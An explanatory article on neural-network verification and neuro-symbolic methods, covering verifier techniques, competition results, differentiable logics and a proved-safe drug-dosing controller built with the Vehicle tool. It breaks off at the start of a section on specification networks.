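# Combining formal verification, neuro-symbolic AI and machine learning to make learned models correct

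## What counts as a correct learned model

A learned model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Programmers choose a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them until the formula's outputs are close to those in the examples. The most common formula of this kind is the neural network. People have trained neural networks to sort photographs, estimate how long an aircraft part will last, and recommend turns to aircraft on course to collide.

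A learned model gets its parameters from training, and a person can tell almost nothing about whether the model is correct by reading them. Three research communities work on this problem, each with a different definition of correctness. Machine learning researchers measure how often a model answers correctly on examples kept out of training. Formal verification researchers try to prove mathematically that the model meets a written requirement on every input in some set. Neuro-symbolic AI researchers combine neural networks with explicit rules and concepts that people can name, and they consider a model correct if its answers agree with the rules.

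### One function and three tests of it

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function. This function is often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Two small networks in Bollig's notes show how little a network's weights can reveal about what it computes. Both have two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. The first has weights of 1, 0 and −1, and one line of algebra shows that it computes max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which is the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it appears to approximate the first network with an error of less than 2 per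 cent. But on (10, 0) it returns 10.853, which is more than 8 per cent too high. The error grows when the first input is far above the second, which was not the case for any of the three earlier points.

Accuracy on held-out data has the same weakness on a larger scale. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes the common practice of training and testing a network on finite sets of inputs, then expecting it to generalise to unseen ones. Accuracy estimates how often the model will fail on data like the test data, but it gives no assurance about any particular input. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues therefore compare it to ordinary software testing, which is necessary but never sufficient.

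Proving a model correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the model must do. It usually consists of a condition on inputs and a condition on the resulting outputs. For Bollig's second network, one could require that whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 10, the output lies within 0.1 of the larger input. The point (10, 0) is a counterexample, meaning an input on which the model violates the specification. One counterexample is enough to show that the model doesn't meet the specification, however many other points pass.

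A correct animal classifier labels a picture of a dog as a dog, but proving that it does requires a mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that definition would probably not need a neural network. Verification researchers have mostly studied properties that they can define, most often local robustness, which requires the model to give the same answer for every input within a set distance of a given one. For an image x0 and a distance ε, every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x0 by at most ε must get the same class. That class does not have to be the right one, so a classifier that labelled every image "cat" would be perfectly robust.

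Robustness is a much harder test than accuracy, even for networks trained specifically to be provably robust. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for six such image classifiers used in this annual contest between verification programs. One network labels 83.54 per cent of its test photographs correctly, but only 66.04 per cent are both labelled correctly and proven robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. For a network of the same design tested at 8/255, the figures are 57.19 and 35.49 per cent. The gap includes both real counterexamples and cases that the program could not settle in 1,000 seconds.

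The third test, agreement with rules and concepts, deals with the concept "dog" directly. The concept is given a name, a network recognises it, and the rules are written using that name. Whether the name then refers to dogs is a separate question, discussed below.

### How a verifier proves something

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. It can prove the specification, return a counterexample, or stop without a result. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every specification it accepts as input. Most methods search the set for an input on which the network violates the specification. If no such input exists, the specification holds.

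A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the main techniques. Let

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with x1 and x2 both in [0, 1],

and let the specification be y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bounds are the least computationally demanding method. The verifier passes a lowest and a highest possible value through the network, one operation at a time. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the output of the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the output of the second. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2, which proves y ≤ 2 but not y ≤ 1.5. The bound is too weak because the method treats the two neurons as independent. They can never both be 1, because one is positive only when the other is zero.

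Splitting into cases recovers this. If x1 ≥ x2, the second ReLU is zero and y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If x1 < x2, the first ReLU is zero and y = x2 − x1, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover all inputs, so y ≤ 1 everywhere and the specification holds with a margin. This method, called branch-and-bound, computes a bound and, where it is too loose, splits the problem into cases and bounds each one again. A verifier can also branch on the inputs. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four small squares, and plain interval bounds give y ≤ 1 on each.

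A third way is to keep better track of how the neurons depend on one another. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs with this bound gives y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. The inputs cancel, which proves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. Verifiers that pass such linear bounds through the layers, and branch only where the bounds are too loose to prove the property, have won the recent competitions.

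The computation these methods require grows quickly. Each ReLU whose sign the bounds don't determine can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons can produce up to 2^300 cases. Halving every input range once divides the input space into 32 boxes for a network with five inputs, and into 2^3072 boxes for one that takes a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values.

### Collision avoidance, the first real success

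ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype used 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers as input (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five possible pieces of advice: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the one with the lowest score.

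With inputs like these, an engineer can write down what safety requires. One of the ten properties in the standard set covers an aircraft that is straight ahead and flying towards one's own. It requires that when the distance, angles and speeds fall within certain ranges, "no action" must not have the lowest score. The inputs already represent distance and heading, so no one had to define what an approaching aircraft looks like.

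*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues, introduced the solver that made such properties provable. Existing solvers for logic and arithmetic easily handle the linear part of a network. But each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, which makes the search space grow exponentially, as the follow-up paper *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex solves the linear constraints first and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. It can often ignore many of the neurons altogether. The method is sound and complete, and it analysed networks ten times larger than earlier tools could.

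Some of the original verification questions took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds each. The property holds in 139 combinations and has a counterexample in the other 47. Four of the ten properties are checked on all 45 networks, and a verifier cannot tell whether a counterexample means that the network gives bad advice or that the property is too strict. An engineer has to decide that for each failure.

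Interval bounds are also too loose on full-size networks, as they were in the small example. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on 40 ACAS Xu questions. Interval bounds, as computed by a commercial MATLAB library, proved none. NNV3's own method represents a set of possible values as a centre plus weighted directions, with linear constraints on the weights, so it keeps the dependence between neurons that intervals lose. Its approximate version proved 19 of the 40, in under a second each on average. The exact version is complete, but that guarantees an answer only with unlimited time. It proved 17 and reached the 900-second limit on another 17, so the incomplete version was more useful here.

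### What verifiers handle now

The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, count eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 30 sets. The winner, a verifier named α,β-CROWN from a team at the University of Illinois, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. That is 94 per cent, but more than a third of the questions concern networks with a single hidden layer. Results on individual benchmarks say more:

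| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
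| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last row looks like the triumph of the table, and partly is. But some of those 18 specifications let only a single pixel change, and the size of the permitted change matters as much as the size of the network. The vision transformers have under a thousandth of VGG-16's parameters, and well over a third of the questions about them stayed open. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models, and they contain products and exponentials that are harder to bound than ReLU. To make them tractable at all, the people who proposed the benchmark used only two or three layers, and the resulting models label about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. No tool proved a single traffic-sign question. (Percentages here can also mislead in the other direction, since for several benchmarks the proposers removed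 the easy questions beforehand.)

Language models are far outside this range. In a paragraph headed "Verified Models Are Not Real Models", Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the typical benchmark, which has at most a few million parameters, with language models that have hundreds of billions. VGG-16 is larger than the typical benchmark but still far smaller than these language models. Tumlin and colleagues report that NNV3 cannot yet handle networks with attention, the central operation of a transformer.

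NNV3 widens the range of networks and properties that can be verified. It can verify networks whose weights are slightly off, as happens when engineers round them to save memory, and it covers video classifiers and networks that work on graphs such as power grids. It also checks a form of fairness, which requires that changing only a person's sensitive attribute does not change the model's decision. For two small networks trained on census data, it proved this for 87 to 89 per cent of the people tested. Under a stricter requirement, which also lets the other attributes vary by up to a tenth, the share fell to 22 per cent for one network and 27 per cent for the other. As with ACAS Xu, the specification was easy to write because the inputs have names.

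When proof is infeasible, NNV3 can use sampling instead. Its developers applied this mode to TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in pictures, using 9,230 samples for each of three specifications. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the method guarantees that a new input from the same distribution has at least a 99.9 per cent probability of producing an output inside the computed set. This is a much stronger guarantee than an accuracy score, but it is not soundness, because the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs. It also offers little protection against someone who chooses inputs deliberately.

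Verifiers can themselves give wrong answers, because they are programs and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. One newcomer had the most, 955, mainly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. But NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, had 94, and even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark whose designers had deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers had an AI coding assistant write over two months, placed second and had none. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. They accept a claim of proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so false claims can go undetected. On the vision transformers, ACT claimed to have proved all 200 specifications, while the overall winner proved 123. The proposers had already filtered out most specifications with counterexamples, so hardly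 any could turn up to contradict a false claim. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which is a reason to treat its 200 claimed proofs with caution.

Many proofs also treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so an input close to the boundary of a specification can violate it on one machine and satisfy it on another. Ladner and colleagues now check every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment, which makes the verdict reproducible but does not remove the ambiguity. A longer-term aim is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

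Specification formats are also becoming more expressive. One benchmark concerns neural networks that predict how to run a power grid. Their predictions must satisfy physical laws and equipment limits. For example, the net power at each node must equal the flow through the lines connected to it. The older specification format had no sines or cosines, so the benchmark adds layers to the network that calculate each violation, and the verifier bounds the result. A new version of the format, released this year, allows nonlinear arithmetic and more than one network in a specification.

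Correctness is harder to specify for sentences than for power grids. The safeNLP benchmark in the table comes from Marco Casadio and colleagues, who wanted filters that recognise, among other things, when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. They took such questions, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and had a language model turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the numbers for each question and its rewordings, and the specification requires the filter to answer "yes" everywhere in the box. The best tools settled all 1,080 boxes and found that the specification failed in 662. Even a proof for a box does not establish the rule that people care about, because the link between "asks whether it is human" and a region of numbers is a human guess. The box may contain points that no sentence produces, and it may miss a rewording that nobody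 thought to generate.

### Where the rules enter

Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs, so requirements can again be stated in meaningful words. For example, a network might take a camera image and output two scores between 0 and 1, p for "pedestrian" and q for "brake". The rule "if there is a pedestrian ahead, brake" then becomes q ≥ p. Designers can introduce this rule at three places.

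During training, designers can add a constraint loss, a penalty such as max(p − q, 0) that is zero when the outputs obey the rule and grows as they violate it. The drug-dosing controller in the next section depends on one. A constraint loss encourages the model to obey the rule but doesn't guarantee that it will do so on new images. Training can also shrink the penalty either by raising the braking score q, as the designers intended, or by lowering the pedestrian score p, which they did not intend.

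The architecture can enforce the rule with a final layer that replaces q with the larger of p and q. The output then satisfies the rule for every image, however the model was trained. This guarantee follows from the construction, so proving it requires no search.

After the network runs, a separate component can compare the two scores and override the car's action when they conflict. This leaves the trained network unchanged, which is convenient when somebody else built it. Designers can also use a verifier at this stage to check beforehand whether the network alone obeys the rule on a whole set of images.

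In all three arrangements, a model can satisfy the rule and still act wrongly because the network has misread the scene. If a pedestrian steps into the road and the network outputs p = 0.02, a braking score of q = 0.02 satisfies q ≥ p and the car drives on. The failure is in the grounding, the link between the symbol "pedestrian" and the people in the street. This problem did not arise in verifying ACAS Xu because its symbols were distances and angles, although a faulty sensor could still supply wrong values.

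### One rule in three roles

A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, named three uses of a logical rule for a learned model. The rule can be a safety condition, which the model must meet on every input in some set. It can be a source of supervision, which guides training where labelled examples are scarce. Or it can be an explanation of why the model answered as it did. Engineers might hope to use one rule for all three, so that they could train the model with it, prove that the model satisfies it, and show it to the user.

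The same specification can do the first two jobs, serving as both the training target and the property to prove. In ordinary machine learning, a test is unreliable if the model trained on the test data, because it may have memorised them. A proof is equally valid whether or not training used the same specification, because it covers every input in the set. The provably robust photograph classifiers above were trained for robustness and then proved robust. This approach reduces accuracy, and no proof protects against a wrong specification, since the model learns the mistake in training and the verifier then certifies it.

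Explanation is the difficult requirement, because a property can be true of a network without explaining what it computes. The earlier network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) satisfies the safety condition y ≤ 1.5, but so does a network that always outputs zero. A good explanation would be "y is the distance between the two inputs", which also implies the safety condition. A rule can therefore both explain a network and establish its safety if it captures what the function computes. Such a rule is easy to find for two inputs, but nobody has one for an ACAS Xu network. The property about an approaching aircraft rules out one piece of bad advice, and a network could satisfy it by never advising "no action", so it wouldn't explain to a pilot why the system recommended a strong left turn.

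People want explanations like "The car braked because there was a pedestrian", but such an explanation may be accurate for one image while the rule behind it fails on others. Supporting it requires showing that the model's pedestrian score caused the decision and that the score tracks whether pedestrians are present. Verifiers can help with the first part by proving that certain features of an input are enough to fix the model's answer. Computation on the weights alone can't establish the second part, because it depends on the world outside the network.

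## A drug-dosing controller proved safe from one written specification

Each proof about ACAS Xu covers a single piece of advice, so none shows that two aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how the aircraft move and what the network recommends next. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) proved a result about a whole system. In their model of a medical device, a neural network chooses each dose of an antibiotic. They proved that, under stated assumptions, the drug's concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses follow.

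They wrote the requirement on the network once, in a language called Vehicle. Its compiler translates a specification into a constraint loss for training, questions for a verifier, and code for a theorem prover, a program that uses a small trusted core to check mathematical proofs people write in it. The dosing rule was therefore the training target, the property to verify, and an assumption in the proof about the patient.

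### Splitting the proof

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *Vehicle* with a smaller problem, which Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Moore posed in 1990 for an ordinary controller. A car driving in a cross-wind must never leave a straight road 6 metres wide. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's distance from the centre line is wrong by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading x0 and the previous reading x1, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c(x).

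Write N for the network, S for the software around it, W for the model of the world, and Φ for the safety property of the whole system. The method is to find a specification ψ for the network alone such that both of these hold:

ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

A verifier proves ψ(N). A person proves the other statement in a theorem prover. That proof covers every function that satisfies ψ, so it doesn't contain the network's weights. If engineers retrain the network, they only have to run the verifier again.

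For the car, ψ is

|c(x) + 2x0 − x1| < 1.25 whenever |x0| ≤ 3.25 and |x1| ≤ 3.25.

The numbers follow from a little algebra. Let p be the car's position now and q its position one step earlier. With no steering and no change in the wind, the car would drift by another p − q and reach 2p − q. Steering adds c(x), and the wind adds at most 1 in either direction. By ψ, c(x) is within 1.25 of x1 − 2x0. The readings are slightly wrong, so 2x0 − x1 can differ from 2p − q by up to 0.75 (the error in the current reading counts twice). The steering therefore cancels 2p − q except for these errors, and the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so ψ applies again at the following step and, by induction, the proof covers any number of steps.

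Automatic tools can analyse a network and its surroundings together by calculating, step by step, which states the system could reach. They need no hand-written proof, but their guarantees cover only a fixed number of steps, rarely more than a few hundred according to Daggitt and colleagues. A proof by induction covers any number of steps, but someone has to find ψ and write the proof. Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already split proofs in this way, but they joined the two halves on paper, so no program checked that both used the same ψ.

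### The same rule in other units

Networks learn best from rescaled inputs. The car's network does not receive x0 and x1 in metres but z0 = (x0 + 4)/8 and z1 = (x1 + 4)/8, which lie between 0 and 1. In these terms, with y as the network's output, the rule becomes

2.75 < y + 16z0 − 8z1 < 5.25 whenever z0 and z1 lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625.

An expert on cars could check the version in metres but would hardly recognise this one. Without a tool like Vehicle, engineers write separate versions for the theorem prover, the verifier and the training code, and rely on their own judgement that all three express the same requirement. The 2025 paper calls this difficulty the embedding gap. In Vehicle, the user writes the rule in metres together with the rescaling function, and the compiler does the algebra. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the compiler converts it back into metres.

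Vehicle can express only what its verifier, Marabou, can handle. Marabou accepts only linear conditions, and the compiler rejects rules that mix "for every" with "there exists". The compiler also points to the part of the specification that caused the problem, which matters because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

### The rule as a loss

Suppose the car's current reading is 1 metre and the previous one was 0, so x = (1, 0). The rule then requires an output between −3.25 and −0.75. If the network outputs −0.5, the sum c(x) + 2x0 − x1 is 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.25. DL2, a 2019 scheme for turning logical rules into losses, translates "a ≤ b" into max(a − b, 0). The constraint loss is therefore 0.25, and training changes the weights to lower the output.

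The rule covers a whole region of inputs, so training on a single input is not enough. Training programs search the region for an input with a high loss, adjust the weights to reduce that loss, and search again. They usually add this loss to the ordinary loss for wrong predictions.

Rules also contain "and", "or" and "if", and each needs a numerical translation. A set of such translations is called a differentiable logic. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) compares several differentiable logics and finds that they distort the rules in different ways.

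DL2 adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or". Its main defect is that the loss is flat wherever the rule holds. If the car's network outputs −0.8 at (1, 0), the sum is 1.2 and the loss is zero. The same output at (1.1, 0) would break the rule, but a search starting from (1, 0) has no slope to follow towards that violation.

Fuzzy logics give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In Gödel logic, "and" is the smaller of the two degrees, so training receives a signal only about the worse condition. Łukasiewicz logic uses max(a + b − 1, 0) for degrees a and b. Conditions true to degrees 0.4 and 0.5 give 0, and slightly improving either still gives 0, so training receives no signal about either one. Multiplying the degrees avoids this flat region, but writing a condition of degree 0.5 twice lowers the result to 0.25.

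Every translation of "and" has at least one such problem. Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation on the real numbers has all three of these properties: repeating a condition changes nothing, the grouping of conditions does not matter, and improving any one condition always improves the result.

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), which Flinkow and colleagues published in May 2026, gives up the property about repetition. It uses the whole number line, with zero or less meaning that the rule holds. "a ≤ b" becomes a − b, which goes below zero when there is room to spare, so the slope never disappears. For "and" it uses

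(1/p) · ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)),

a smooth version of the larger of a and b that approaches the true maximum as the setting p increases. In the example with output −0.5, the upper limit of the car's rule gives 0.25 and the lower limit gives −2.75. At p = 1 the formula combines them into 0.30, and about 95 per cent of the training signal goes to the upper limit, the one the network violates.

QLL still distorts rules. Joining a condition to itself with "and" adds (ln 2)/p to its value, which is 0.14 at p = 5. Two conditions that each hold with a margin of 0.1 therefore get a combined value of 0.04, which wrongly counts as a violation. With "or" the error is reversed, and two conditions that each fail by 0.1 count as satisfied. Flinkow and colleagues prove that the value is zero or less exactly when the rule holds, but only in the limit where the smooth formulas become the ordinary maximum and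 minimum. Such errors can make training less effective, but they can't produce a false proof, because the verifier checks the original rule and not the loss.

To compare the logics, they trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, items of clothing and photographs of dice, then used Vehicle and Marabou to check whether each rule held for all small changes to a test image. The figures in the table are averages over five training runs. STL in the table is a measure Varnai and Dimarogonas designed for another logic.

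| Rule | Images | Proved without the rule in training (%) | DL2 (%) | STL (%) | QLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right class scores above a threshold | Digits | 2.0 | 24.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| The right class scores highest | Digits | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Clothing outscores all footwear, and vice versa | Clothing | 19.0 | 31.0 | 25.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one of each two opposite faces is visible | Dice | 6.2 | 3.2 | 10.6 | 14.7 |

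QLL only ties with STL on the threshold rule, although Flinkow and colleagues claim substantially higher rates for QLL on every rule. The threshold rule contains a single comparison and no "and" or "or", so the rise from 24.2 to 93.4 per cent probably comes from letting the loss fall below zero, which STL also does. QLL does better than STL when several comparisons have to hold together. The runs varied a lot (the standard deviation on the 46.0 is 23.2), and the dice set has only 68 test photographs. QLL also reduced accuracy somewhat, for example from 87.4 to 85.2 per cent on clothing.

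The experiments also show that testing a rule by searching for violations can be misleading. After training with DL2 on the clothing rule, the search found no violation near 99.8 per cent of the test images. Marabou proved the rule for only 31.0 per cent, found counterexamples for about 32 per cent, and timed out after 30 seconds on the rest. With fuzzy logics, more than 92 per cent of the digits appeared to satisfy the highest-score rule, but Marabou proved it for none of them. The flat regions hampered both the training and the search because both used the same loss. When Flinkow and colleagues repeated the search with the QLL loss, it found violations for over 99 per cent of those digits.

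They cannot yet explain why QLL works better, and they have no formula for how low the loss must be to guarantee that the rule holds. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues also described guaranteeing that a network trained with a constraint loss satisfies its specification as an open problem. With a loss alone, the only way to know whether the network satisfies the specification is to run the verifier. If it returns a counterexample, the network must be trained again.

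### Dosing

The device gives vancomycin, an antibiotic, at regular intervals. The network computes the size of each dose from the current concentration of the drug in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

A standard model from pharmacology treats the body as one container of volume V, which absorbs the drug at a rate ka and eliminates it at a rate ke. A dose D then produces, after time t, the concentration

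C(D, t) = D · ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

This rises to a peak at time t* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of what remains from each dose.

The specification ψ requires the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose to stay within the safe limit. The file that Vehicle generated for the theorem prover sets ka to 4.5, ke to 3.5, V to 10 and the limit to 30, though the paper gives no units. With these values, the concentration from a dose peaks after about 0.25 time units at 0.0415 times the dose. If the concentration is already 20, the network may give a dose of at most about 241. A second rule forbids negative doses.

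With L as the safe limit, the theorem is:

*Suppose that the time between doses is at least t\*, that the starting concentration lies between 0 and L, and that C + C(N(C), t\*) ≤ L for every concentration C from 0 to L. Then the total concentration lies between 0 and L at every time, after any number of doses.*

N(C) is the dose the network gives at concentration C, with the patient's other data held fixed. When Daggitt and colleagues state the main theorem informally, they omit the condition on the network and claim the result for "any neural network". That would be false, since a network that always gave a dose of 1,000 would take the concentration above 41 with its first dose. The version they prove includes the condition.

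The proof is again by induction, this time over doses. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to the next dose. Doses are at least t* apart, so all earlier doses are past their peaks and their combined contribution falls from then on. The new dose adds at most its own peak, so the total afterwards is at most the concentration when the dose is given plus that peak. By ψ, this sum is within the limit.

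Without the timing assumption, the drug level from an earlier dose could still be rising when the network chose the next one, so the current concentration would understate how high the level would go. Daggitt and colleagues think a real device could plausibly follow this restriction. In the generated file, doses are 2 time units apart, eight times as long as the drug takes to peak. By then less than 1 per cent of a dose's peak concentration remains, so with these numbers the build-up that makes the induction necessary hardly occurs.

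The team trained a network with Vehicle's constraint loss to show that the specification can be met. The network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU neurons and about 9,000 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, and Marabou proved that it satisfies the rules. The rest of the argument is a proof of about 1,200 lines in the theorem prover Rocq. Most of the work on that proof was calculus, and the team had to add a fact about the derivative of the maximum of two functions to Rocq's mathematical library. The exponentials at the peak may be irrational, so the specification uses decimal bounds for them, such as 0.4149 and 0.4150, and the Rocq proof shows that the true values lie between those bounds.

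As printed, the rules given to Marabou do not quite imply the theorem's condition. Marabou has difficulty with strict inequalities, so the team adapted the rules, and the generated file contains a different condition for concentrations above 99 per cent of the limit, where the dose must be greater than zero and less than 0.001. At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose takes the total above 30. The excess is at most about 0.00004, and a slightly larger margin in the theorem would cover it. That amount would not matter to a patient, but a formal proof is meant to make such judgements unnecessary.

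### What the theorem prover takes on trust

Rocq checks every step of the 1,200 lines, but it accepts as an axiom, without proof, that this particular network satisfies ψ. The network appears only as the name of an unknown function from five numbers to one.

Vehicle keeps the network outside the theorem prover because verifying large networks inside one has so far been impractical. Trained networks can have millions of parameters, and PyTorch, which many people use to build them, has about 3,500 operations. Earlier attempts to verify networks entirely inside a prover supported three of these operations and still became slow. As of 2025, the largest network verified this way had a few hundred neurons. Keeping the network outside also makes it easier to support several provers. Vehicle now works with Agda, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Rocq, and each needed fewer than 1,000 lines of new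 compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for training and verification. The team proved the car safe in all four provers.

The conclusion about the patient therefore depends on several things that Rocq does not check, including that the verified network is the one in use. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and a Rocq or Agda proof stops working if the file changes. Vehicle's links to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra do not have this safeguard yet.

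The compiler must also translate the specification correctly. By 2025 the Vehicle team had proved in Agda that the training loss and the verifier's queries match the original specification, but they had not proved this for the code sent to theorem provers. The 2026 paper adds a pen-and-paper argument for the main step of that translation. The argument relies on the compiler's type checker and some other components being correct.

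An unchecked "yes" from Marabou is weak support for a proof about a medical device, because verifiers have bugs, as this year's competition showed. One remedy is for the verifier to output its reasoning as well as its answer. For example, take the network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), and the claim that y ≤ 1.5. For the case x1 ≥ x2, the verifier could output the facts y = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0, which together give y ≤ 1. A checker only has to confirm this arithmetic, do the same for the other case, and make sure that the two cases cover every input. This is much simpler than finding the right cases, which may take hours of search, so a much smaller program can do it.

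Daggitt and colleagues point to existing work on verifiers that produce such proofs, and to a checker, proved correct in Imandra, that can import them from Marabou. They expect both to fit into Vehicle. In Isabelle/HOL, every theorem that uses the network's property already states it as an explicit assumption, so an imported proof could replace the assumption. But the theorem prover would then need a description of the actual network, which brings back the problem of size. The dosing network, with 192 hidden neurons, is small enough to be a reasonable first test.

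### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proofs about the car and the patient also use exact real numbers, while a physical device would round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216. A network that adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts it again returns its input unchanged in real arithmetic, and a verifier using real numbers could prove this. In 32-bit arithmetic, the network turns an input of 1 into 0.

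Trained networks seldom have such extreme weights, but a tiny rounding error can still break a rule that holds with almost no margin. Some devices also store weights with as few as 4 bits, which changes the function much more. *No Soundness in the Real World*, a paper by Szász and colleagues at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, is about the failure of such proofs for deployed networks. In the same year, Daggitt and colleagues called handling reduced precision in verification an open problem. Engineers could require a margin larger than any possible rounding error, such as a limit of 1.2 for the car instead of 1.25, but someone would have to prove how large the error can get on the particular hardware.

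The annual competition uses VNN-LIB, the shared format for questions to verifiers. Until recently, the format had no way to specify a number type, so users could not state which kind of arithmetic a proof should cover. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the flaws of the first version. That version also had no formal grammar, so developers implemented incompatible variants. It did not define which mathematical problem a question stood for, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered it correctly.

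In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, every input and output has a declared type, such as a 32-bit floating-point number, and each question has an exact mathematical meaning. This meaning was difficult to define because a question refers to a network in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, which has no formal definition. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its number types and the function that each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They formalised the whole standard in Agda to check that it is consistent.

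That gives tool developers a definite basis for judging whether their tools are correct. It does not make verifiers account for rounding, and the ONNX part is still missing. A working group has been writing a formal definition for a subset of ONNX since 2024 and has announced no release date. Until it finishes, the standard refers to the function that a network file computes in 32-bit arithmetic, but there is no official definition of that function.

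### The patient in the model

Even with exact arithmetic and a checked verifier, the theorem would be about a modelled patient. The Rocq proof holds for any positive absorption and elimination rates that differ from each other, but Marabou must be run with specific rates, so its result covers only patients with those rates. Someone whose kidneys clear the drug more slowly would need a new verification run, and perhaps a new network.

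The dosing model also leaves out measurement error, which the car's theorem allows for. Suppose the true concentration is 22 and the blood test shows 20. The network may then give a dose of 241, which adds about 10 at its peak and could raise the true concentration to nearly 32. An error bound like the car's 0.25 would fix this, but the permitted doses would be smaller. Drug that was in the blood before treatment affects the first dose, but the formal total counts only the doses that the device has given.

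The rules set a maximum dose but no minimum, so a network that gave hardly any vancomycin would pass every check and leave the infection untreated. For the same reason, ψ does not explain the network's decisions. A doctor who wants to know why it chose 180 and not 90 learns from ψ only that both doses were safe. The car's rule comes closer to an explanation because it keeps the output within 1.25 of x1 − 2x0, the steering that would cancel the drift and bring the car back to the centre. That rule can roughly describe what the controller does because the task is so simple that the formula alone would keep the car on the road.

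Both examples rely on quantities that instruments can measure, such as metres from a centre line or the concentration of a drug. The Vehicle team do not think their method is easy to apply to images or language, where nobody has a formula for what the input shows.

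## Using a second network to say what a stop sign is

"Brake when a stop sign is in view" is a simple rule for a driver, but a stop sign is as hard to define in pixels as a dog. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed using a second neural network instead. Suppose f is the network that drives the car. Engineers train another network, g, only to recognise stop signs, and the rule becomes

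if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate, for every image x.

Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A verifier can work with this rule because g, like f, consists of sums and ReLUs. But in any resulting proof, "stop sign" means any input for which g outputs yes.

### Two networks in one formula

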